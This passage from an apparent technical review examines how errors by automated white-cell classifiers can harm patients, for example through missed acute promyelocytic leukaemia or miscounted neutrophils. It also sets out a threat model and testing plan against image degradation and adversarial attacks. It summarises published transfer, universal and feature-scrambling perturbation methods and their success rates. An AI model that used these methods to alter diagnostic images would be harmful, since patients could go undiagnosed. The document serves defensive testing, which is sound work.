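| Other white cell | Neutrophil, during chemotherapy | Overlooks a dangerously low neutrophil count | Hours, if the patient has a fever | The blood analyser's own count, fever |
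| Neutrophil | Other white cell, during chemotherapy | Gives unneeded antibiotics or postpones chemotherapy | Days to weeks | The blood analyser's own count, a repeat test |
| Band or younger neutrophil | Segmented neutrophil | Is slower to suspect a bacterial infection | Hours to days in severe infection | Temperature, blood pressure, cultures |

The evidence for the APL rows comes from a treatment guideline and studies of patients who died early. The other rows are mostly inferred from how doctors use the counts.

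Laboratories treat blasts as a critical finding and tell the clinician urgently, so if they miss a blast, the clinician gets no urgent warning. This matters most when no one yet suspects leukaemia. In *Advantages of AI-based whole blood film scanning for blast detection*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied 17 patients who had blasts and very low white cell counts. Some had come to hospital with a fever, a cough or mouth ulcers, and not all were under the care of haematologists or oncologists. For patients like these, the smear may be the first clue. The team compared instruments and did not measure how missed blasts affected patients.

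A cell wrongly labelled as a blast at least gets a second look. If the reviewer accepts the label, the patient may have a bone marrow aspiration, in which a doctor draws marrow out through a needle. In *Transformer-Based Hematological Malignancy Prediction from Peripheral Blood Smears in a Real-World Cohort*, Dasdelen, Kukuljan and colleagues (2025) tested a model that uses up to 500 cells to predict a patient's diagnosis. Of the test patients it classified as having a malignancy, 13.5% did not have one. Using the model's probabilities, the team cut this to 8.7% without missing a case of acute leukaemia. They present the reduction as fewer unnecessary aspirations, but they worked with stored images, so no patient has yet avoided an aspiration as a result.

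Confusing bands with segmented neutrophils probably does the least harm. The Croatian study showed that laboratory staff disagree so widely about bands that the exact count is already unreliable. An error that hides myelocytes or metamyelocytes is more worrying, since healthy blood does not normally contain them.

### Why APL is an emergency

*Management of acute promyelocytic leukemia* (Sanz, Fenaux and colleagues, 2019) sets out the recommendations of an expert panel of the European LeukemiaNet, a research network. The panel recommends that anyone with suspected APL go into hospital immediately. Doctors should start all-trans retinoic acid (ATRA), a drug related to vitamin A that makes the leukaemic cells mature, on the basis of clinical suspicion and a review of the blood smear, without waiting for genetic confirmation. They should stop it if the genetic tests do not support the diagnosis.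 They should also transfuse platelets and clotting factors as needed, and avoid lumbar punctures and central venous lines, which can cause serious bleeding.

A false alarm for APL therefore does fairly little harm. According to *Acute Promyelocytic Leukemia: Pathophysiology, Diagnosis and Clinical Management*, ATRA is harmless in other types of acute myeloid leukaemia. However, the European panel restricts arsenic trioxide, the other main drug for APL, to patients with genetic confirmation.

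A missed case does far more harm, and there is little time to correct the mistake. *Risk stratification for early mortality in newly diagnosed acute promyelocytic leukemia* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) followed 313 patients at five South Korean hospitals. Forty-one of them (13.1%) died within 30 days of arriving, 31 of them in the first week. Bleeding inside the skull killed 22 of the 41. *Predictors of Early Death in Acute Promyelocytic Leukemia* (Infante, 2025) cites a median of four to seven days from diagnosis to a fatal bleed, and a median of four days for ATRA to reverse the clotting disorder. A two-day delay from a misread smear may therefore take up much of the time in which the drug could have worked. *Acute Promyelocytic Leukemia in the Real World* reports five-year survival of up to 93% among patients who survive the first week.

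How much a delay raises the risk is less certain. In the South Korean study, 39 patients received their first dose of ATRA more than 24 hours after arriving. After adjustment for age and white cell count, their rate of early death was almost three times that of patients treated sooner (hazard ratio 2.95, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 6.28). The confidence interval is wide, and the study was retrospective. Kim and colleagues also point out that doctors who gave ATRA promptly probably gave transfusions promptly as well.

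*Acute promyelocytic leukemia: where did we start, where are we now, and the future* describes another retrospective review in which delay was not a statistically significant cause of early death. The patients who waited were generally less ill at the start, which could have hidden an effect. Infante cites Swedish registry figures that are harder to dismiss. Early death rates were 24% in 1997–2008 and 26% in 2009–2013, even though doctors were following the advice to give ATRA early. Prompt ATRA seems to help, but it doesn't save everyone.

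Some patients die before they receive any ATRA. In an older Swedish study that Infante cites, 29% of patients died within 30 days, and 35% of those who died had never received the drug. In studies from the United States, Italy and Portugal, between 2.5% and 4.8% of all patients died before receiving it. Infante attributes such deaths to late diagnosis or to catastrophic bleeding at the outset, but the figures do not show how many deaths were due to each.

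He, Hu and colleagues (2013), in *Clinical characteristics of acute promyelocytic leukemia manifesting as early death*, come closest to documenting harm from late recognition. They reviewed 26 patients with APL who died early and identified weekend or holiday admission without immediate diagnosis or prompt treatment as a major cause. A classifier that missed the abnormal cells could plausibly cause the same delay, but this is an inference. None of these studies traces a death to a misread image. Such a case would more likely appear in a coroner's file or a device-incident report than in a cohort study, so its absence here is only weak evidence that such deaths don't occur.

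### Which wrong label an APL cell receives

*Artificial intelligence-assisted early screening of acute promyelocytic leukaemia in blood smears*, a study of Mindray's MC-100i, shows why it matters which class a misread cell is assigned to, as well as how many cells are misread. All 192 patients had come to an emergency department with bleeding symptoms, and 46 of them had APL. The instrument recognised 3,301 of 5,260 abnormal promyelocytes, a recall of 62.8%.

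Of the 1,959 abnormal promyelocytes that the instrument misread, it labelled 563 as promyelocytes, 465 as blasts, 211 as myelocytes and 162 as metamyelocytes. Any of those labels should make the operator look more closely. The 519 labelled as monocytes, about 10% of all the abnormal promyelocytes, are more dangerous because monocytes are an ordinary finding. The instrument tended to mistake cells with fewer granules for blasts or monocytes. Gleghorn, van den Boogaart and Gibbs (2019) similarly warn in *Automated detection of acute promyelocytic leukemia using an ADVIA 2120i* that the sparsely granular variant of APL can resemble monocytes.

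A classifier can also learn the wrong cue. Tsutsui and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a public set of immature cells from blood smears to separate patients with APL from those without. Its performance was mediocre, with an AUROC of about 0.77. The team then applied their other network, which labels visible attributes, to the promyelocytes in the test images to see what the misclassified cells had in common.

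The classifier tended to miss promyelocytes from patients with APL when the cytoplasm was blue, and to label promyelocytes from patients without APL as APL when it was not. Blue cytoplasm happened to be more common among the patients without APL in the training set, and the classifier had apparently learned this coincidence. The team found no support in the medical literature for using the colour in this way.

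One weakness of the method is that the attribute network learned only from normal cells and can misjudge the colour of cytoplasm in outside images. However, the researchers inspected the actual images before concluding that the correlation was spurious, which makes the finding more believable. If it is right, a batch of stain that made cytoplasm slightly bluer could push every promyelocyte on a slide towards "not APL". Sysmex, which sells digital morphology analysers, supported the project.

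### From cell errors to patient errors

A doctor treats a patient, not a cell, and one correctly labelled blast may be enough to start an investigation. Suppose a 200-cell count contains 10 blasts and the classifier's recall for blasts is 0.87. If its errors are independent, so that missing one blast makes it no more likely to miss the next, the probability of missing all ten is

(1 − 0.87)^10 ≈ 0.0000000014,

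or about 1 in a billion. A classifier that misses one blast in eight would then almost never miss such a patient.

However, the errors may not be independent, because all the pictures come from one smear, with the same stain, lens and lamp. If a fault affecting the whole slide cuts recall to 0.10, the probability of missing all ten blasts becomes 0.9^10, or 35%. An attacker who perturbed every picture could have the same effect.

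The next table gives the chance that a 200-cell count reports no blasts, ignoring other cells misread as blasts. It also accounts for random variation in which cells the camera photographs.

| Blasts among the patient's white cells | Perfect classifier | Recall 0.87 | Recall 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 17% | 82% |
| 5% | Below 0.01% | 0.01% | 37% |
| 20% | Practically zero | Practically zero | 2% |

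At 1% blasts, a recall of 0.87 makes little difference, because even a perfect classifier would report no blasts almost as often, by chance. According to *Evaluation of the New Beckmann Coulter Analyzer DxH 900*, the World Health Organization's cut-off for acute leukaemia is 20% blasts in the blood or marrow. At that level, the report would usually still include a blast or two even with the slide-wide fault, but the reported share would be around 2%, which looks much less urgent.

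The MC-100i missed more than a third of the abnormal promyelocytes but found at least one in all 46 patients with APL. The paper's abstract gives a clinical sensitivity of 95.8% and a specificity of 100%, but those figures are predictive values. By the usual definitions, sensitivity was 100% and specificity 98.6%. Experts at the microscope found that abnormal promyelocytes made up 1% to 84% of the white cells in these patients. At 1% and a recall of 0.628, a 200-cell count would have a 28% chance of reporting none, even if errors were independent. Success in 46 patients from one hospital therefore gives little assurance for patients with few abnormal cells. The paper lists Mindray as one of its affiliations.

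The same data suggest that real errors do cluster. The instrument wrongly labelled 107 cells as abnormal promyelocytes. If those errors had been spread at random among all the other cells, they would have affected roughly 70 of the 144 patients without APL, but they affected only two. The remaining errors must have been on the smears of those two patients or of patients with APL. Clustering means that fewer healthy people receive a false alarm, but it also makes the instrument more likely to miss every abnormal cell on a smear.

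False alarms also multiply when the classifier examines many cells. Suppose it labels 0.5% of normal cells as blasts. It is right about 99.5% of them, yet if the errors are independent, the share of healthy smears with at least one false blast is

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63.

So 63% of healthy people would have a flagged smear. For comparison, the MC-100i classified 49 of 8,191 lymphocytes (0.6%) as blasts, but none of 8,656 segmented neutrophils. At those rates, it would flag about a third of healthy smears with the usual mixture of cells, though the lymphocytes in the study came from ill patients and may have been harder to classify.

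A laboratory could require at least two blasts before raising an alarm. At a false-blast rate of 0.5%, this would reduce the share of healthy smears flagged from 63% to 26%. But even a perfect classifier would then miss 40% of patients with 1% blasts, because their 200-cell counts would contain fewer than two.

### Cells that the camera never photographs

A classifier cannot recognise a blast that is not in the gallery. *Performance of automated slidemakers and stainers in a working laboratory environment* describes a reference method in which two trained observers count a total of 400 cells from at least two films. For a patient with 1% blasts, counting that many cells would lower the chance of finding none from 13% to just under 2%.

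These calculations assume that the photographed cells are a random sample of the white cells on the slide, but Wang and colleagues found otherwise. They examined 157 blood samples with white cell counts of 2.0 × 10⁹ per litre or below, and experts confirmed blasts in 17. In their 200-cell modes, CellaVision's DI-60 detected blasts in 8 of the 17 samples and a newer instrument, the Cygnus, detected them in 9. Each detected blasts in some samples that the other missed, but the two together identified only 11. When the Cygnus scanned the whole film, it detected blasts in all 17.

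Only 32% of the blasts lay in the part of the film that the instruments normally scan. The rest were in the thick end, often in clusters. Most of these samples also had too few cells for the DI-60 to count 200.

The perfect score for whole-film scanning calls for some caution because the experts were validating the instruments' own results, so a blast that no instrument photographed would not have counted as missed. At least one author is also affiliated with the company that makes the Cygnus. Still, the failures of the 200-cell counts are hard to dismiss, and they matter for APL because half the patients in the South Korean study had white cell counts of 2.3 × 10⁹ per litre or lower, close to the range in which the DI-60 had trouble finding enough cells.

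### When a small error crosses a treatment threshold

Some treatment decisions depend on a number, so a moderate error in that number can change the treatment. Chemotherapy often lowers the neutrophil count, which leaves the patient open to infection. Doctors commonly call a count below 0.5 × 10⁹ per litre severe neutropenia, and they treat a fever at that level as an emergency. A laboratory can calculate the neutrophil count by multiplying the white cell count by the share of neutrophils in the differential.

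Suppose a patient has 1.0 × 10⁹ white cells per litre and 60% of them are neutrophils, giving a neutrophil count of 0.60 × 10⁹ per litre. If the classifier misreads a quarter of the neutrophils as other cells, the share falls to 45% and the count to 0.45, below the threshold of 0.5 for severe neutropenia. The doctor might then admit the patient, prescribe antibiotics or postpone the next round of chemotherapy unnecessarily. The reverse error is worse, because a patient whose true count is 0.45 would appear to be above the threshold. Confusing bands with segmented neutrophils does not affect the count if the laboratory includes both as neutrophils.

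Chance would rarely produce an error this large in a full 200-cell count. If the true share is 60%, about 95% of such counts fall between 53% and 67%. But a sample with so few white cells may not yield 200. In the comparison described earlier, the DI-60 found only 8 white cells per slide in such samples. With 8 cells, misreading one neutrophil changes the share by 12.5 percentage points and this patient's count by 0.125.

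The automated blood analyser normally supplies the neutrophil count, and the smear matters only if that result is in doubt, as it often is in these patients. *Performance of the automated Sysmex XN-3000 analyser*, a study of 250 samples in Durban, South Africa, found that infection, chemotherapy and white cell counts of 1.5 × 10⁹ per litre or below all affected the accuracy of the warning flags. It advises laboratories to rely on microscopy in such cases. The neutrophil count is therefore most likely to depend on the smear in patients whose smears contain the fewest white cells.

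### What can still reveal the error

An analyser flag is a useful check on an image classifier because the two depend on different measurements. Blur, a poor stain or an adversarial perturbation in the photograph cannot affect how the cells scattered light in the analyser. Mulatie, Eshetu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy of automated hematology analyzer abnormal flags for detecting hematological malignancies*, combined 28 studies and estimated that flags detect 91% of blood cancers, with a specificity of 89%. But the results varied so much that these averages are a poor guide to how well flags perform in a particular laboratory. Sensitivity ranged from about 40% to 100%, depending partly on the type of flag.

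The flags did much worse in the low-count samples that Wang and colleagues examined. The analyser flagged 45 samples for blasts, but only 8 of them contained any, and it missed 9 other samples that did. Combining flags with other blood results may help. In *Evaluation of the New Beckmann Coulter Analyzer DxH 900*, a rule that considered the blast flag together with anaemia, low platelets or an abnormal white cell count identified every case of acute leukaemia. This was a single study, so the rule would need testing elsewhere.

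Symptoms can also prompt a doctor to question a reassuring smear. Infante reports that more than two-thirds of patients with APL have signs of bleeding when they first seek care. Bruising together with very low platelets should lead to clotting tests whatever the classifier's result. But Kim and colleagues estimate that doctors did not initially suspect APL in 10–15% of their patients, even at large academic hospitals.

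Flow cytometry and genetic tests are much more specific than a smear. A flow cytometer passes cells through a laser beam and measures the proteins they carry, which helps distinguish a blast from a reactive lymphocyte. For APL, the decisive finding is *PML::RARA*, a gene formed when parts of two chromosomes swap places. Liu and Huang (2024), in *Case report*, describe a 35-year-old woman whose APL cells looked atypical. Flow cytometry, chromosome analysis and a test for the fusion gene established the diagnosis, and she was in complete remission by the fifth week.

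These tests are a safeguard only if someone orders them. If the smear appears normal and nothing else raises suspicion, the blood may never reach the flow cytometer. Gleghorn and colleagues add that some hospitals have no on-site access to the tests. The tests can also fail. *Uncovering the PML::RARA Fusion in Cytogenetically Cryptic and FISH-Negative Acute Promyelocytic Leukemia* describes a 23-year-old man with APL who came to an emergency department with a weak arm two days after a dental cleaning and was found to have bleeding inside the skull. A standard genetic test that uses fluorescent probes to find the fusion was negative.

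A repeat smear gives the laboratory a new sample of cells, so it helps when the first count missed the blasts by chance. It helps much less with a systematic fault, because the same mistake is likely to recur if the same machine stains the second smear and the same classifier labels the cells. *Possibilities and limitations of digital microscopy of blood smear* recommends paying extra attention when reclassifying the cells, or checking them under an ordinary microscope, for some samples in which the instrument detects blasts or immature granulocytes. Looking at the glass slide directly avoids faults in the camera, the software or the image file, but not in the stain.

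## Deciding which image changes to guard against

A laboratory can't test a classifier against every possible image change, so it should choose which ones to test based on how likely each change is, how many patients it would affect, and what someone would need to cause it deliberately. Security researchers record these judgments in a threat model, which describes who might interfere with a system, what they want, what they can change and what they know.

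### From the tube to the stored file

The table lists image changes in the order they can arise, from the blood tube to the stored file. The likelihoods are rough judgements about an ordinary hospital laboratory, not measured rates.

| Point | What happens to the picture | Who or what causes it | Knowledge needed | Reach | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube | Cells develop vacuoles and their nuclei change shape | A long wait before someone makes the smear | None | One patient | Common |
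| Stain | Colours shift | A new batch, ageing stain or the wrong acidity | None | Every slide until corrected | Common |
| Focus | Fine granules blur | An uneven film, a dirty lens or mechanical drift | None | One cell or a whole run | Common |
| Lamp | Brightness and tint drift | Ageing or replacement | None | Every slide | Expected over the instrument's life |
| Camera | Colour and sharpness change | Repair, replacement or a second instrument | None | Every slide | Occasional |
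| Compression | Fine detail disappears | A setting that makes files smaller | None | Every saved picture | Occasional |
| Software update | Colour correction or cropping changes | The manufacturer or hospital IT staff | None | Every slide after the update | Occasional, usually planned |
| File, crude tampering | Someone swaps pictures or edits the result | An insider or intruder | Enough haematology to make the result plausible | Usually one patient | Rare |
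| File, computed tampering | Someone adds a perturbation made for each picture | An insider or intruder | Machine learning skills and a substitute model | Usually one patient | Very rare |
| File, fixed pattern | Someone adds the same perturbation to every picture | An insider, an intruder or a dishonest supplier | The same, plus a set of similar images | Every slide until discovered | Very rare |

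Accidental image changes require no knowledge of the classifier, and all of them are more likely than tampering. *Now You See It, Now You Don't* (Foote, Asif and colleagues, 2021) lists compression, rescanning, and differences in scanners and staining among the unintended causes of variation in tissue images. Blood smears are prepared and imaged in much the same way.

The number of cells an image change affects matters as much as how likely the change is. A single blurred image rarely causes a patient's leukaemia to be missed, but a bad batch of stain can affect every blast on every slide that day.

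The remedies differ too. A dirty lens is ordinary degradation, and cleaning it solves the problem. A permanent change of stain supplier is a distribution shift, and the laboratory has to retest the classifier on slides prepared with the new supplier's stain. A software update may also require retesting, even if the images look identical, because the manufacturer may have changed the classifier itself.

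Tampering with an image can change the classifier's answer only if it happens before classification. An analyser that classifies cells as it photographs them leaves little time for this, and altering the archived copy later would not change the labels it had already proposed. Images sent to another site for classification are more exposed. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites remote consultation as an example.

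They also suggest that someone could build a perturbation into glass slides or coverslips during manufacture. This seems especially far-fetched for blood smears. The software cuts out each cell separately, so a pattern fixed in the glass would fall on a different part of every picture.

### How little an attacker needs to know

A white-box attacker has the classifier's internal parameters, and a black-box attacker does not. Some black-box attackers submit many images to the classifier and learn from its outputs. Others use a transfer attack, which doesn't require querying the classifier. They train a substitute model on similar images, compute a perturbation on that model, and hope it also works on the classifier.

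Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, tested white-box and transfer attacks on the three clinical tasks that Ma and colleagues later used: detecting diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma. Each classifier was a ResNet-50 trained first on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and then on the medical task. For the transfer attacks, they computed the perturbations on a second network of the same design. They also tried an adversarial patch, a visible sticker-like image that works on any picture. The classifiers' accuracy was as follows.

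| Images | No attack | White-box PGD | Transferred PGD | Transferred patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% | 3.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% | 9.7% |
| Skin images | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% | 1.4% |

The classifiers' average confidence stayed above 90% under the transferred PGD attacks, so users could not have spotted the errors by looking for low probabilities. A patch would be less useful to an attacker against a white-cell classifier, because an operator looking through the gallery of cell images would almost certainly notice it.

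These transfer attacks were close to the easiest case for an attacker because the substitute matched the target so closely. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) tested substitutes that matched less closely. It used retinal photographs, chest X-rays and stained lymph node tissue, with two network designs and a limit on pixel changes of about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255. The attacker could not query the target. The table gives the target's AUROC, averaged over FGSM and PGD attacks. "Pretrained" means first trained on ImageNet.

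| Target and substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained target, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained, same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pretrained, different designs | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Target without pretraining, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Neither pretrained, same design | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Neither pretrained, same design, different training images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
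| Neither pretrained, different designs and training images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

On the retinal photographs, an attack that was already damaging became completely successful when both networks were pretrained. Bortsova and colleagues think that pretrained networks keep some of what they learned from ImageNet, and that this leaves their decision boundaries close together, so a perturbation that crosses one tends to cross the other. The effect was largest where pretraining had most improved accuracy. On lymph node tissue, where pretraining had not improved accuracy, pretraining both networks made attacks weaker. The study tested only three kinds of image, so this pattern needs checking on others before it can be treated as a rule.

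Different training images also weakened the attack, even when they came from the same source. This matters for white cells because so many research classifiers are trained on the same few public collections, such as Raabin-WBC and the Barcelona images, which an attacker can also download. A manufacturer that trains on its own private images makes the attack harder, though its classifier might still start from a public pretrained network.

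Bortsova and colleagues are more cautious than Ma and colleagues about how easy medical systems are to attack. In their transfer attacks, the perturbations became visible before they reached full strength. The researchers judged visibility by eye themselves, and they recommend a blinded test with medical experts.

### One pattern for every picture

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker computes in advance and adds to every cell image, including images they have never seen.

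*Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021) tested the effect of adding a single pattern to many different images, using skin images, retinal scans and chest X-rays and seven network designs. Against Inception V3, a widely used design, one pattern changed the answer on 90.0% of skin images, 73.9% of retinal scans and 79.8% of X-rays. Random patterns of the same size changed between 3% and 12% of answers. By the paper's definition of size, the largest change to any pixel was about 10 brightness levels for skin images and X-rays and 15 for retinal scans. Patterns could also be designed to produce a particular wrong answer. One made the network call 94.4% of skin images melanoma, compared with 12.2% for a random pattern.

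But the patterns transferred poorly to other model designs. Those computed on Inception V3 changed, on average, about 45% of other designs' answers on skin images, 10% on X-rays and only 2% on retinal scans. Patterns aimed at a chosen class had no effect on other designs beyond chance. Hirano and colleagues suggested that transfer might be stronger for colour images with more classes, a description that fits white blood cell images fairly well.

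The 2026 study by Wang and colleagues found much stronger transfer. It attacked seven pathology foundation models, which turn a tissue image into a list of numbers called features. For each model, the team trained a simple classifier to sort the features into nine tissue types. Earlier universal attacks had mostly tried to push images across the boundary between classes. This one tried to scramble the features themselves, by finding the pattern δ that minimises the average of

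cos(f(x), f(x + δ)), with |δ_i| ≤ ε,

over the training images. Here f(x) is the list of features for image x, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. While computing the pattern, the team randomly masked parts of it and dropped some of the model's internal connections, so that it would not depend on the quirks of one model.

They computed the pattern in about 13 minutes, using 900 images and one model, UNI2-h. They then added it, unchanged, to images that had not been used to compute the pattern or train the classifiers.

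| Model | Accuracy without the pattern | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h (used to compute the pattern) | 97.4% | 12.3% |
| Virchow2 | 97.2% | 25.5% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.4% | 48.7% |

Guessing among nine types would give about 11% accuracy. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, as expected from the arithmetic of small changes. The same computed pattern lowered accuracy by 16 to 52 percentage points on a separate collection of tumour images. It also worked on two convolutional networks, although the team had computed it on a vision transformer. On one image set, accuracy fell from 92.75% to 46.89% for one network and from 83.14% to 20.01% for the other.

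However, the pattern could change a pixel by up to 20 (presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255), which is five times the common limit of 4/255. Wang and colleagues describe the altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals. That may be true of busy tissue, but a pattern might be easier to notice against the plain background of many white-cell images.

The larger budget may explain part of the difference from the 2021 results, but the method probably matters too. The pattern transferred less well when the team used an ordinary classification loss or left out the random masking. So the poor transfer that Hirano and colleagues found could reflect their attack, and a laboratory should not count on poor transfer for protection.

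Harm to single images also does not always carry over to the whole slide. When the team attacked SlideChat, an assistant that answers questions about entire slides, overall accuracy fell only from 54.2% to 49.1%, but accuracy on one hormone receptor question fell from 79.3% to 60.6%.

Simple countermeasures helped only partly. Blurring the images removed most of the effect but also removed diagnostic detail, and a new pattern designed to withstand the blur still worked. A small detector network recognised 99.66% of images carrying the pattern and wrongly flagged 1.31% of clean ones. In a 200-cell count, it would wrongly flag two or three images per clean smear on average.

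None of these studies used blood cells. The untargeted universal patterns that Hirano and colleagues computed made classifiers assign most skin images and retinal scans to the same few classes. If something similar happened on a blood smear, the report might show 80% basophils, which any technician would question. A universal pattern could therefore disrupt a laboratory's work for a day, but it is a poor way to hide one patient's leukaemia. An attacker trying to hide it would do better to alter only the images of blasts. Wang and colleagues computed separate patterns for single tissue types, and these cut accuracy to 29.8% on new images of the targeted type. But the attacker would first have to know which images showed blasts.

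### Whether anyone would do it

Sceptics argue that anyone who can alter an image before the software classifies it can probably also swap the image or edit the result, without using machine learning. They could even change what the image shows. *CT-GAN* (2019) describes attackers who add or remove visible signs of disease in scans. *Jekyll* (2021) takes a similar approach, on the grounds that ordinary adversarial examples are ineffective when a professional also examines the image.

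A little direct evidence supports that last point. Foote and colleagues computed a universal pattern that made a network miss the tumour in 319 of 376 tissue images it had classified correctly. They separately perturbed 20 tumour images, each with its own pattern, and showed a pathologist two copies of each original and each altered version. The pathologist recognised the tumour in 17 of the 20 originals in one round and 18 in the other, and in 18 of the altered images both times. Only one pathologist was tested, but the result makes sense because a blast is still recognisable after its image is perturbed.

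In a white-cell laboratory, an operator's ability to recognize a misclassified cell protects the patient only if the operator looks closely. A perturbation would not make a blast look like a lymphocyte to the operator, but it would make the classifier put the blast in a gallery of, say, sixty lymphocytes, where nobody expects it and it is easy to miss.

The other side's main reply on access is that a perturbation leaves a more convincing record than an edited result, which no longer matches the stored pictures. After an adversarial attack, the pictures look right and the software really did propose the wrong label, so an investigator might well mistake the attack for an ordinary error. Finlayson and colleagues add that swapping in another patient's image is risky, because retinas, chests and skin are nearly as distinctive as fingerprints.

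This second argument is much weaker for blood. One person's lymphocyte looks much like another's, so someone who wanted to hide blasts could replace them with normal lymphocytes from a smear with similar staining. The first argument also has an answer. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) proposes storing a hash of each image when it is captured. A hash is a short code calculated from the file, and it would almost certainly change if even one pixel did. Checking the hash would therefore reveal a faint perturbation as readily as a swapped picture, unless the attacker could also replace the hash.

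Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects that such controls would also stop doctors from working around a bad automated decision. He argues that an attack and a well-meant workaround can look the same when nobody knows the true answer. For example, a technician might brighten a borderline cell until the software gives the label she thinks is correct. But Slee is mainly concerned with billing systems. In a white-cell laboratory, the operator can correct the label directly, so preventing changes to the image takes away very little discretion.

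The strongest argument for taking the threat seriously is that some people have a motive to alter images. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that medical fraud in the United States cost as much as $272 billion in 2011, and the case of a Florida dermatologist sentenced to 22 years in prison after more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. They argue that if an insurer required a classifier to confirm each diagnosis, a dishonest doctor could perturb borderline images that no reviewer could confidently dispute. Insurers could also alter images to hide mild disease, and drug companies might alter images taken after treatment to make a trial appear successful. Bortsova and colleagues point out that people like these would already be inside the system.

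These scenarios are all hypothetical, and they fit a routine blood count poorly because payment does not usually depend on which cell type the software reports. The nearest parallel would be a leukaemia drug trial that used a software count of blasts to decide whether the drug had worked. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies an attack as a security problem should offer at least one convincing example of who would use it. Such an example is hard to find for an ordinary differential that an operator reviews.

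No one has clearly documented an attack on a patient's images. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote in March 2019 that sophisticated adversarial attacks had "yet to be found" in health care, and the Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research centre, said they had yet to make a significant impact in the real world. Those statements are more than seven years old. In their June 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues call their work "ethical hacking" and describe how an attack might happen, not one that did. Their paper is consistent with there still being no clinical case, but does not confirm it. A successful attack could also be mistaken for an ordinary error.

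Shared public models make the threat more plausible than it was in 2019. *When Background Matters* (2026), which attacks medical models that read both images and text, assumes the attacker can use only publicly released models and cannot see the target's internals. Wang and colleagues say their results put even proprietary diagnostic systems at risk. This is an extrapolation, because their experiments used research models. However, a commercial product built on one of those models would inherit its weaknesses.

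If an operator reviews every label from a hospital's white-cell classifier, a bad stain or a blurred lens is far more likely to harm a patient than an image change computed to fool the classifier. An intruder would also have simpler options. Deliberate attacks would be a greater concern if the laboratory dropped the review, sent its images elsewhere for classification, or let money depend directly on the classifier's output.

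### A threat statement for a hospital laboratory

Bortsova and colleagues advise developers to ask whether users have a motive to manipulate the system's output, and whether they could alter its input without detection. In the laboratory described here, few people have a motive, but some staff and suppliers could alter files. The statement below uses their categories of an attacker's goal, capability and knowledge, and adds accidental changes.

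| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| System | A digital morphology analyser proposes labels for up to 200 white cells per smear. An operator reviews every picture before releasing the result. |
| Errors that matter most | Blasts or abnormal promyelocytes labelled as lymphocytes or monocytes, and errors that move a neutrophil count across a treatment threshold. |
| Ordinary degradation (first priority) | Old samples, fading stain, blur, lamp drift and compression. The laboratory expects at least one of these every week, and one fault can affect a whole day's slides. |
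| Distribution shift (second priority) | A new stain supplier, camera, analyser, software version or hospital. The laboratory expects this a few times a year, and it affects every slide afterwards. |
| Possible attackers (third priority) | A member of staff, a supplier or an intruder who can change pictures before the software classifies them. |
| Attacker's goal | To hide or invent leukaemic cells in one patient's result, or to make all results unreliable, for example to demand a ransom. |
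| Attacker's capability | Can change every pixel by up to 4/255 in every picture from a smear. Cannot change the glass slide, the blood analyser's counts or the classifier's parameters. |
| Attacker's knowledge | Knows the likely network design and pretraining, and can train a substitute on public cell images. Does not have the classifier's parameters and cannot query it freely. |
| Worst case to test as well | An attacker who has the parameters, and larger budgets up to the point at which the laboratory's own staff begin to notice the change. |
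| Outside this statement | Swapped pictures, edited results and altered software. Access controls, stored hashes and audit logs have to deal with these, since a more robust classifier would not help. |
| Reasons to rewrite it | The operator stops reviewing every cell, pictures go to another site for classification, or a payment or trial result comes to depend on the software's label. |

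## Testing a white-cell classifier

A laboratory should test a classifier against the most likely failures first, then against deliberate attacks. Each step also provides a baseline for the next. If a classifier already misses a third of the blasts in clean images, the laboratory can learn little about the effect of a perturbation from a low score on perturbed images.

| Step | Pictures | What to record |
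|---|---|---|
| 1. Split by patient | All of a patient's pictures go into either the training set or the test set | Patients and cells in each class |
| 2. Clean baseline | Unaltered test pictures | Recall and precision for each class, and every confusion between classes |
| 3. Ordinary degradation | The same pictures with blur, noise, colour and lighting faults at several severities | The same figures for each fault and severity |
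| 4. Another laboratory | Pictures with a different stain, microscope or camera | The same figures for each laboratory |
| 5. Standard attacks | The test pictures, perturbed by PGD with restarts and by AutoAttack at several budgets | The same figures for each budget |
| 6. Adapted attacks | The test pictures, perturbed by an attack built around the classifier's defences | The lowest figures that any attack produces |

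The classifier has to stay the same throughout. If someone retrains it after seeing the results, the next test needs new patients.

### Keeping patients apart

Cells from one smear share a stain, a lamp and a camera, and a patient's leukaemic cells often look alike because they descend from a single mutated cell. If a patient's cells are split between the training and test sets, a classifier can score well by recognising the slide. Keeping all of each patient's cells in the same set prevents this.

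A classifier is harder to test when each class comes from a different source. *Retrieval-Augmented Vision Foundation Models for Robust Leukemia Cell Classification* (Zamora, Zuniga and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers trained to distinguish single cells of acute lymphoblastic leukaemia (ALL) from those of acute myeloid leukaemia (AML). Every ALL training picture came from C-NMC, and every AML one came from a collection in Munich. The team used three pretrained networks: DinoBloom, trained on blood and marrow cells; BiomedCLIP, trained on biomedical pictures; and CLIP, trained on everyday pictures.

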